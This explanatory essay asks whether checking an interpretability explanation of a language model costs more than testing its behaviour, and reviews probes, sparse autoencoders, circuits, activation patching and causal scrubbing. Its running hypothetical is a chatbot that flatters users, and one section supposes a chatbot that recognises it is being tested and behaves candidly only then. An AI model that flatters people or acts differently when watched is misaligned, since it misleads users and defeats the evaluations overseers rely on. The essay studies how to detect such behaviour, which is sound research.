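# The Paradox of Practical Interpretability: When Checking an Explanation Costs More Than Testing the Model

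## What an explanation of a model is, and the argument against relying on one

Interpretability is the study of what a trained artificial intelligence model computes internally. The field exists because nobody writes down the rules that a modern model follows. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and training then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough to use. Developers can look at every weight and still be unable to say why the model gave one answer and not another.

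Interpretability researchers try to produce explanations (many say "interpretations"), which are simplified, human-readable claims about what a model computes internally and how that produces its behaviour. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a well-known critique of the practice, points out that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, not how the world works. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, the postcode's role in the decision is the explanation, even if people who live there reliably repay their loans.

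An explanation leaves things out, so somebody has to check it against the model. The sceptical argument about practical interpretability is that, for many of the questions people have about a model, this check may take more work than running the model and looking at what it does.

### Two ways to find out whether a chatbot flatters

Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot flatters users. A user pastes in a café business plan that has no budget for rent, and the chatbot calls the plan excellent.

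The company's staff could write 1,000 business plans, each with an obvious flaw, and submit every plan twice, once saying that a stranger wrote it and once saying that the user has worked on it for two years. They would then count how often the chatbot praises the plan without mentioning the flaw. If the true share of such replies is $p$ and they have $n$ replies, the standard error of the measured share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 1,000 replies is at most 1.6 percentage points. A gap of ten points between the stranger's plans and the user's own would be far too large to attribute to chance. This is a behavioural test, or black-box test, in which the staff run the model on inputs they choose and judge only its outputs. The result holds for business plans like the ones they wrote. It doesn't show why the chatbot flatters, or whether it does the same with poems or with somebody's theory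 about their chest pains.

The other approach is to look inside the model for whatever produces the praise. If the staff found that the chatbot internally represents that the user made the work, and that this makes praise more likely regardless of quality, they would have an explanation. They would also have a reason to expect the chatbot to flatter users about their poems without testing it on any. Most of the practical appeal of interpretability comes from being able to predict behavior in untested cases like this.

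### What an explanation is made of

A chatbot processes text in small pieces, which are words or parts of words. For each piece, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. A model with 60 layers and 4,000 numbers per layer would produce 240 million activations over a conversation of a thousand pieces, and a person would learn little about flattery by reading them.

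A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. They seldom find a concept in one number, because each number tends to be part of many unrelated patterns, so they usually look for a direction, a fixed set of proportions among the thousands of numbers. If $a$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the direction, the feature's strength is the dot product $a \cdot v$. In the chatbot, one direction might score high whenever the user made the thing being discussed, and researchers might label it that way. The label is a guess from examples, though, and the same direction might also score high on any text in the first person.

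When researchers know in advance which concept they are looking for, they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. For flattery, they would collect a few thousand conversations, label each reply flattering or candid, record the activations $a$, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is near 1 for the flattering replies. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's reply depends on that information.

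A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept in advance. It is a network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It turns $a$ into a much longer list of strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds from these an approximation $\hat{a} = \sum_i f_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is one direction in the dictionary (constant terms aside). A common version of the training minimises

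$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Afterwards somebody, or another model, looks through the passages on which entry number 20,417 is strongest and decides that it means "effusive praise". Whatever part of $a$ the approximation misses stays outside the explanation.

Even with a good list of features, researchers don't know how the praise comes about. To find out, they look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. The chatbot's flattery circuit might consist of a few attention heads (components that move information from one word's position to another's) that carry "I wrote this" forward to the start of the reply, and some later components that make words of praise more probable. The usual evidence for a circuit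 comes from an intervention, in which researchers change or delete an internal component and see how the output changes.

Steering vectors let researchers intervene along a direction. To compute a steering vector $s$, researchers subtract the average activation over candid replies from the average over flattering ones. While the chatbot runs, they replace its activation $a$ with $a + \alpha s$. If the praise increases when $\alpha$ is positive and disappears when it is negative, they have found something that controls flattery, but it may not be what causes flattery when nobody intervenes.

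Finally, an activation verbaliser is a model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. For the activations just before the verdict on the café, it might produce "the user is proud of this plan and hopes for approval". This output is easier to read than any other tool's, but it comes from a language model, and language models can write plausible sentences that are false.

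Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. A claim about the café reply can be clear, sensible and useful in a meeting but have very little faithfulness.

### The argument and the dilemma

The case against relying on explanations for practical purposes then runs as follows.

1. An explanation omits detail. One that kept everything would be as unreadable as the model.
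2. Because it omits detail, it may be false of the model: the omitted part may be what produced the behaviour.
3. So somebody has to validate it, which means testing whether it is true of the model, as opposed to merely plausible.
4. Validation consists in comparing what the explanation predicts with what the model does.
5. For a practical question, what the model does is the very thing people wanted to know, and often they can sample it directly.

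If all five hold, the company should skip the circuit analysis and run the model on its 1,000 business plans. This argument is reconstructed from the work of people who were arguing about rather different things, and no single author seems to have published it in this form.

Rudin makes a stronger version of the argument that an explanation that leaves something out may be false. She reasons that if an explanation were completely faithful, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes this passage and argues against it. Rudin was criticizing post hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first one's inputs and outputs. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly concluded that most methods of that period were at best reliable near one particular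 case and misleading about the model as a whole. Tools that work on a model's own activations have an advantage because they use data from inside the model they describe, but they still omit a lot. An SAE discards its reconstruction error, and a circuit is by definition a part of the model.

Rudin's version seems too strong, however, because omission alone doesn't make an explanation false. A road map can leave out the trees and still show the roads correctly. Hatherley and colleagues argue that even a literally false explanation can be worth having, as idealised models are in science. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw saliency maps, overlays that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. This result favours explanations, but the evidence of their benefit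 came from measuring how well the radiologists performed, not from inspecting the maps.

Readers also cannot be relied on to notice a bad explanation, which is why the argument requires validation. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study in which post hoc methods generated reassuring explanations for untrained models. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports on 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were shown a biased model and its explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

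The claim that validating an explanation comes down to watching the model is ambiguous, because "what the model does" can mean either its ordinary replies or its replies after an intervention on its internals. The company wanted to know only about the ordinary replies. A check may also need far fewer cases than a full survey of the behaviour. So someone can accept every premise and still deny that validating an explanation always takes as much work as answering the original question by sampling.

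Lawyers have based a policy proposal on the last premise. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should rely less on explanation and more on what they call validation, by which they mean behavioural testing of a system's outputs, not checking an explanation. They consider validation more practical and cost-effective where explanation is not feasible. Their argument is legal and economic, and they give no cost figures for either approach. They add that output testing must not become an excuse for keeping systems opaque.

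So far this is an argument about thrift. It turns into a paradox when one asks where an explanation would be worth its price:

- Where people can test the behaviour, they can validate an explanation of it, but they hardly need one.
- Where people cannot test the behaviour, they need an explanation, but they have little to validate it against.

The café plans are an easy case. For a hard one, suppose the company fears that its chatbot is candid with testers but flatters paying customers. A model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. More test conversations will not settle the matter, because they may be unrepresentative of conversations with customers. A true account of the chatbot's internals could settle it, but the natural way to check whether the account is true would be to observe the chatbot in the conditions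 that testers cannot reproduce.

The dilemma is also a reconstruction, though others have made similar arguments. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where the supplier and the user of an explanation both want it to be accurate, from adversarial ones, such as a company having to justify refusing a loan. Her concern is the supplier's motive, whereas the dilemma here arises because there is nothing to compare the explanation with. Afroogh and colleagues observe that explanation models tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundaries, where small changes can change the output, and that these are the non-obvious cases where a person is most likely to want an explanation.

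The two-line version of the dilemma is also a bit too simple. Testability comes in degrees. If the chatbot produces disastrous flattery once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, and whether that counts as "can test" depends on the budget. An explanation of unobservable behaviour may also have observable consequences.

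### Krishnan: a means mistaken for an end

Philosophers and computer scientists had most of these ideas before anyone applied them to chatbots. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who ask for interpretable systems usually want something else. Hatherley and colleagues list three of the worries she examined: that a doctor who cannot follow a system's reasoning has no justification for accepting its output, cannot detect discrimination in it, and cannot rationally resolve a disagreement with the system. Behind each worry is a goal, and explaining the system's internals is one possible way to reach it. Krishnan writes that insisting on that way "artificially constrains the solution space by characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

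Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper of the same name, distinguishes a causal explanation from a justification. Someone who asks a colleague why she gave an answer wants her reasons, not a list of the neurons that fired. Similarly, a perfect circuit diagram would show the company how the chatbot came to praise the café, but the company would still have to judge whether the café deserved it.

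*EIS II*, a post from the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, turns Krishnan's point into a parable. In 2015 users found that a Google image service labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice spends heroic effort on the neurons and weights involved and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model accordingly, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees hardly any Black people in it, and suggests more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem. Bob's remedy is what experimenters call a baseline, the simplest competing method, and the post's moral is that Alice's work should face the same standard as his. A parable is not evidence that Bob usually wins, of course. (One reader replied that Google's own remedy, at least as of 2018,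 had been to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.)

Krishnan's argument is narrower than its title suggests. She says it is not a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. It removes the presumption in favour of looking inside a model, so methods have to be compared separately for each goal. If every other method fails for some goal, interpretability is the only means left.

### Shen: trust from running the model

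Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, defends a stronger thesis in *Trust in AI* (2022). Shen holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in a model, and that the ability to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient.

The argument depends on how he defines trust. To trust a model is to trust it on a contract, which specifies the data it will meet, the tasks that measure its behaviour on those data, and a rule for what counts as success. The question of trust is then the probability

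$$P(\text{the model succeeds on the contract} \mid B),$$

where $B$ is a body of "behaviour certificates", pieces of evidence that each support some conclusion about how the model behaves. For the chatbot, the contract might be that it mentions the missing rent in at least 95 per cent of flawed plans, whoever wrote them.

Shen then describes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know the model exists. At level 1, they know of it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any input, and at level 3 they can also see and understand its insides. Level 2 is enough, because the contract concerns only behaviour, which people can then measure on any task and any data. They do not need the understanding that level 3 adds. Understanding a model without running it is not enough, at least when the model is complicated. Programmers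 may trust a ten-line script after reading it, but they test anything longer, and Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

Most of this follows from the definitions. Someone who believes that a model can pass every test for the wrong reasons, and so be untrustworthy, will reject the contract as an account of trust. Shen anticipates this objection. He acknowledges that some requirements, such as adherence to ethical principles, are hard to write down as measurable behaviour, and he advises working harder at writing them down.

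Shen himself states the more serious limit. When testers have plenty of samples from the contract's data and a clear definition of the tasks, they can estimate the model's performance directly. When the contract is vague, or the data do not exist before deployment, they have to infer performance from substitutes. Shen recommends estimation over inference, which is sound advice for anyone who has the choice, but the company with the two-faced chatbot does not. His distinction between accessible and inaccessible contracts is nearly the same as the dilemma above. For testers with an inaccessible contract, his proof that level 2 suffices shows only that running the model on the right inputs would be enough if they had them. He grants that interpretability can help there, since it may need less data and can cope with vague contracts, but he adds that it creates a second-order problem of whether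 to trust the explanation.

### The regress of justification

An earlier blog post, *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), which compares the debate with an older one in economics, describes that second-order problem as a regress. People want reasons for a model's output before they rely on it. An explanation method offers some, but those reasons need justification too, and without it the original problem remains. For example, if the company doubts its chatbot and uses a verbaliser, a second model, to explain what the chatbot's activations mean, it then needs a reason to trust the verbaliser as well.

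The post uses the regress to argue for models simple enough to need no separate explanation, such as short decision trees, wherever these are available. Rudin recommended the same. This doesn't help with chatbots, because nobody can write a decision tree that discusses business plans. For chatbots, the obvious way to stop the regress is to rely on the explanation method's record of right answers on cases people could check, and building that record requires testing.

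The philosopher of science Juan Durán rejects reasons internal to a model as justification for its output. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), he calls it circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that computed it. He holds that belief in an output is justified when a reliable system produced it, and that the signs of reliability lie outside the algorithm. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the medical form of this view, in which models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and those standards permit some opacity.

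But Durán's main example is a problem for the view that black-box tests are enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal, and reported a predictive accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels as a control, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, as it should have. The network passed by the usual technical standards. Durán nevertheless denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their facial traits, since criminality is a social and legal category and nothing in the test connects it with the shape of a mouth. His signs of reliability therefore include expert knowledge and scientific practice as well as performance. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* adds that when the decision to deploy a model needs a moral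 justification, robust human procedures have to provide it, because a reliable process does not. Somebody therefore has to justify a behavioural test too, by defending the choice of inputs and the meaning of the score. This takes fewer steps than justifying an explanation, because the outputs can be observed directly.

### Four possible ways out

Defenders of interpretability can combine several answers to the dilemma. They can argue that explanations are reusable. Once a company has validated an explanation of its chatbot's flattery, it might apply that explanation to many later questions, so that each takes less work than running fresh tests. They can also use an explanation to decide what to test, which can be useful even if the explanation is false. For example, staff with a hunch that "the user made this" matters can test the chatbot on poems and judge by the results. Finally, they can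 rely on transfer from cases with known answers, above all from model organisms. Researchers deliberately train these models to have a known flaw so that they can score detection methods before using them on a model whose flaws nobody knows.

Or they can reject the practical standard and defend understanding as a goal in itself. The field is currently divided on this. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability use whatever methods work on a practical goal. They judge those methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can measure yet, so the methods have to outperform the baselines. Ambitious interpretability aims at a full understanding of how neural networks work. Its supporters can accept that sampling takes less effort as a way to find out whether a chatbot flatters users, and still want to know how the flattery comes about.

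## How an explanation is checked against the model

Whether validating an explanation is just a more indirect form of behavioural testing depends on what validation involves. Researchers first state the explanation precisely enough that it could turn out false. They then work out what the model should do if the explanation is true, preferably something it wouldn't do otherwise. Finally, they change the model's internals or choose new inputs, and measure how far the result is from the prediction.

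For the chatbot that praises café plans, the hypothesis might be that a direction $v$ in the activations carries the information that the user made the work, and that this information causes the praise. If so, removing $v$ should make the chatbot treat the user's plans like a stranger's. The staff can remove it by replacing the activations $a$ with $a - (a \cdot v)v$, where $v$ has length 1. Suppose the chatbot normally praises flawed plans 30 percentage points more often when the user wrote them. If the gap shrinks to 3 points, the result supports the hypothesis, at least for business plans. If it only shrinks to 28, either something else causes the extra praise or $v$ is the wrong direction. The staff could also test the hypothesis without changing the activations, by trying the chatbot on users' poems.

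### Deleting part of a model

Researchers call removing part of a model ablation. Later components take that part's output as input, so researchers have to replace it with something. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares three substitutes: zero, the component's mean output over some set of inputs, and its output on another input chosen at random, which is known as resampling. Zero is arbitrary and may be far from the component's usual output. A mean can be just as unnatural. If a component always outputs either −1 or 1, its mean can be 0, which the rest of the model never receives in normal use. Redwood Research prefers resampling because it uses a value that the component really produces but that has no connection with the current input.

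Researchers can test a circuit by deleting everything outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient to produce it. They can also delete only the circuit to test whether it is necessary, which it is if the behaviour collapses.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make in such a test, including the substitute value, the size of the deleted pieces, and whether to delete them at every word or only at some. No two of the seven earlier papers they examined had made the same choices. When they retested published circuits, seemingly trivial changes in method altered the scores a lot. They conclude that a circuit's score partly reflects how researchers chose to test it.

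### What a score of 0.9 means

Researchers often summarise such a test as the share of loss recovered. A language model's loss is its average penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability $p$, usually $-\ln p$. Researchers measure it on the same texts for the intact model, for the model with some part deleted, and for the model with the explanation's version of that part substituted. Then

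$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose researchers replace one layer's activations with an SAE's approximation. The model's loss is 3.0 when intact, 5.0 with the layer deleted, and 3.2 with the approximation. The score is $(5.0 - 3.2)/(5.0 - 3.0) = 0.9$. A score of 1 would mean that the approximation works as well as the original activations, and a score of 0 would mean that it works no better than deleting the layer.

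The score depends heavily on how the researchers delete the layer. If they had used a more destructive method that gave a loss of 8.0, the same approximation would have scored $4.8/5.0 = 0.96$.

The score of 0.9 also can't tell us which inputs the missing tenth affects, because all three losses are averages. If the approximation increases the loss by an average of 0.2 over 1,000 texts of equal length, the loss could rise by 0.2 on every text. It could also rise by 10 on each of 20 texts and stay the same on the other 980, or rise by 1.2 on half the texts and fall by 0.8 on the other half. If users describe their chest pains in those 20 texts, the explanation fails where the company would most want to rely on it, but still scores 0.9.

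Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found real cases of this. Their score has the same form, but it replaces the loss with the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one. In one of their tasks, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. A circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models, and each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. They also mixed the box questions with arithmetic in one dataset and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits from either task alone did badly on the other, so the combined circuit apparently contained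 two mechanisms, which a researcher would have had no reason to suspect from its scores alone.

### Swapping activations between runs

Deletion can show that a component matters. To find out what information it carries, researchers use activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the Eiffel Tower run. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to shift the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information is somewhere else.

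Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran into this problem at OpenAI while studying how a model tracks whether a variable in a Python program is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching would have missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt, although the model can't do the task without it. In their early experiments, it was easier to get good scores with patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

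Patching can also test a whole algorithm, provided researchers say in advance what each activation stands for. They write down a simple algorithm, match its variables with places in the network, make the same swap in both, and compare the outputs. Researchers tend to call this an interchange intervention, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list as another name for patching. The underlying theory is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's algorithms. They describe the goal as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of the model's low-level details.

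For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum in one place, and then adds the third. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 7, copy the activations from that place, and insert them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the partial sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. A network that adds the last two numbers first would also output the correct sum on every ordinary run, but after the same swap its partial sum would be 5 + 7 = 12, and it would output 1 + 12 = 13.

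Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to decide which places in the network to match with which variables, and if they try the wrong ones, they may miss a structure that is there.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method, tests all of an explanation's claims together. Researchers make every replacement that would be harmless if the explanation were true, then check whether the model still performs its task.

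Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), researchers should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They should also be able to replace the third number, wherever it enters the computation, with the third number from any other input. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, choosing at random among the allowed replacements at every step, so one run can combine pieces of dozens of inputs.

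Redwood Research tried this on a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers believed that some attention heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while another checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When they specified in detail how the model does the counting, the scrubbed model kept 88 per cent of its performance. It kept 84 per cent when they detailed the other check instead, and 72 per cent when they detailed both. More detailed explanations allow more replacements, so they tend to score lower. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than an informative one, which makes it hard to compare scores between papers.

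Their other test concerned induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same thing will follow it again. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. The low score was useful because it showed that the account was missing something. The researchers revised the account, for instance to include matches of three consecutive words (strictly, tokens) instead of one, and reached 86 per cent.

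The method needs suitable data, since researchers can only swap in activations from inputs they have. It can't separate two properties that always occur together in the dataset, and it sometimes passes wrong explanations. Its strictest form treats every path through the model separately. This is often unworkable for larger models because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller and colleagues note.

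### Testing a feature's description

Researchers can test a single feature's label, such as "effusive praise", by checking whether it predicts when the feature fires. They give a person or another language model the label and some passages that weren't used to choose it, and ask how strongly the feature will fire on each word. They then compare the predictions with the recorded strengths, for example by calculating the correlation. In "a brilliant plan with a terrible name", someone who has only the label would predict a high value on "brilliant" and nothing on "terrible". If the feature fires strongly on both, "strong opinion" may be a better label. The passages should include many where the feature doesn't fire, because otherwise a label that is much too broad will pass.

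A good score still doesn't show that the model uses the feature for anything. Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper, describes a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from late 2025. Researchers replace the feature's real strengths with the predicted ones and check that the model performs as well as before. Predicting only whether the feature is on may not be enough for this test. Gao and colleagues found a node in one of their models that takes three values, depending on whether the text is outside a list, inside a list, or inside a list within a list.

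### Two circuits, three years apart

GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to a circuit of 26 heads that find the names in the sentence, suppress the one that occurs twice and copy the other to the output. It became known as the indirect-object circuit because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

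Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating the heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. This mean preserves the sentence's grammar and the fact that some name is present, so the circuit only had to identify the right name. The intact model scored the right name an average of 3.56 logits above the wrong one (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), and the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of that difference.

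They then ran a harder test, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit contained everything GPT-2 uses for the task, the damage to both should be equal. It was roughly equal for heads chosen at random, but when they searched for the sets of heads that would make the difference largest, they found a gap of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the original margin. When they deleted all the main name-copying heads, the margin fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads began to copy names instead. A cruder circuit without these backup heads passed the sufficiency test about as well as the full circuit.

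Gao and colleagues trained new models designed to be easier to explain. They forced most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models) and trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it to a fixed standard. A node is a single neuron or channel, which is far smaller than an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One channel in it detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

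The team also used a mean ablation, but took the mean over the whole pretraining distribution rather than over inputs that resemble the task. An average over all sorts of Python code contains little that would help with one particular string, so the circuit had to supply more of the computation itself than the indirect-object circuit did. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao calls this a "slightly stronger" notion of faithfulness. When the team instead ablated only the few nodes in the circuit, the models did much worse at the tasks.

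The comparison is a bit unfair to the older work, which explained a model that nobody had designed to be easy to explain. Gao admits that this complicates the comparison, though he guesses that his team's techniques can be extended to existing models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, and that this is not true of ordinary models.

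### How strict the checks are now

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 circuits still don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. They found it much harder to preserve performance when they replaced the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random inputs than when they used the mean. They defend the mean as a reasonable compromise, arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it.

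Gao's own assessment of the field is harsher. He writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone has devised, which is why researchers fall back on weaker ones. He doesn't list the metrics or report individual results, so this is an expert's judgement that others can't check. He treats the room for improvement as part of the case for pursuing full understanding. Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed causal scrubbing, says in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that the method gave "mediocre results" on the indirect-object circuit, and that he doesn't think anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. The team gave up interpretability research a few months after the work on causal scrubbing. Neither Gao nor Shlegeris thinks existing explanations are close to complete,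 but they disagree about whether better ones are feasible.

### Which checks go beyond sampling outputs

Some validation is behavioural testing. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit that detects the repeated name should make more errors if both names are repeated, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. Gao and colleagues noticed that their bracket-counting circuit takes an average over the preceding text, and predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. The intact model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. These are good tests of an explanation, because few people would have expected the failures without it. But they measure only ordinary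 outputs, so somebody who had thought of the inputs could have run the same tests without examining the model's internals. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own examples.

Researchers score a feature's description by using it to predict the feature's activations and comparing the predictions with the actual activations, so they needn't look at the model's outputs. Sampling outputs could not replace this check, but the score is only evidence that the description correlates with the feature.

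Ablation, patching, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing all run the model in states that it doesn't reach by itself. The two adding networks give the same answer to every question, so sampling their outputs can't distinguish them, but a single swap can. These tests differ in how much they reveal about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The 87 per cent for the indirect-object circuit measures behavioural faithfulness, while interchange interventions come closer to testing the intermediate steps.

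Validation is therefore more than behavioural testing, but the objection that it takes more effort still holds. To calculate the loss recovered, researchers measure the intact model's loss, which is a behavioural test, and then run the same texts at least twice more with the model's internals altered. A company that only wants to know how often its chatbot praises bad café plans can stop after testing the intact model. It needs the other runs only if it also wants to know what inside the chatbot produces the praise.

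## Why an explanation that passes its checks can still be wrong

Even if the company makes those extra runs and its explanation of the flattery passes, the explanation may still be wrong, because a check rules out only the rival explanations that would have failed it. If deleting the direction $v$ stops the extra praise for users' café plans, then $v$ affects that praise. But $v$ might stand for "the user made this" or for "somebody worked hard on this". In the company's test conversations, every user who had made the plan had also worked on it for two years, so the results would be the same either way.

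### Doctor or male

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The Spanish sentence needs a gender that the English one doesn't give, so the model has to assume one, and it uses the masculine "el". It may do so just because the masculine is the default in Spanish. But it may also do so because the person is a doctor, and a developer who worries about bias would want to know that.

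Suppose all the doctors in the training data are male and all the males are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that causes the model to write "el". It fires on every sentence about a doctor and every sentence about a man, since these are the same sentences. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is basing gender on profession. If it detects men, it only passes on a gender already stated in the sentence, and its role in producing "el" is no evidence of bias.

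The usual checks can't decide between these as long as the researchers take their inputs from the same data. Deleting the neuron removes "el" either way, and the labels "doctor" and "male" predict its firing equally well. If $D$ and $M$ are the two readings and $E$ is everything the researchers have observed, then $P(E \mid D) = P(E \mid M)$, and by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid M)} \cdot \frac{P(D)}{P(M)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(M)}.$$

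Even a million sentences in which the two properties coincide would leave the researchers' odds unchanged. They need sentences that separate the properties. Lee and colleagues give the example "The doctor is the man", but it still mentions a doctor, so a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor would be more informative. These sentences are easy to write once somebody has thought of both readings, but nobody has a list of the properties that happen to coincide in a real model's training data.

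### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More varied inputs don't always show which explanation is right either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Apart from a little random noise, there are only four possible inputs, so we can know the network's behaviour completely and still not know how it arrives at the answer. It might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first holds and the second doesn't. It might instead compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either holds. These algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

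The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search almost exhaustively. The team first listed every possible circuit, ran each with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

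They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, like the swap that distinguished the two adding networks. Both algorithms passed with a perfect score, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the neurons. In the adding example, the researchers had decided beforehand where to look for the partial sum. Being free to choose both the location and the range of activations that counts as a 1 makes a match much easier to find, which is probably why the swaps were less decisive here.

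Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The number of explanations fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. The team also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

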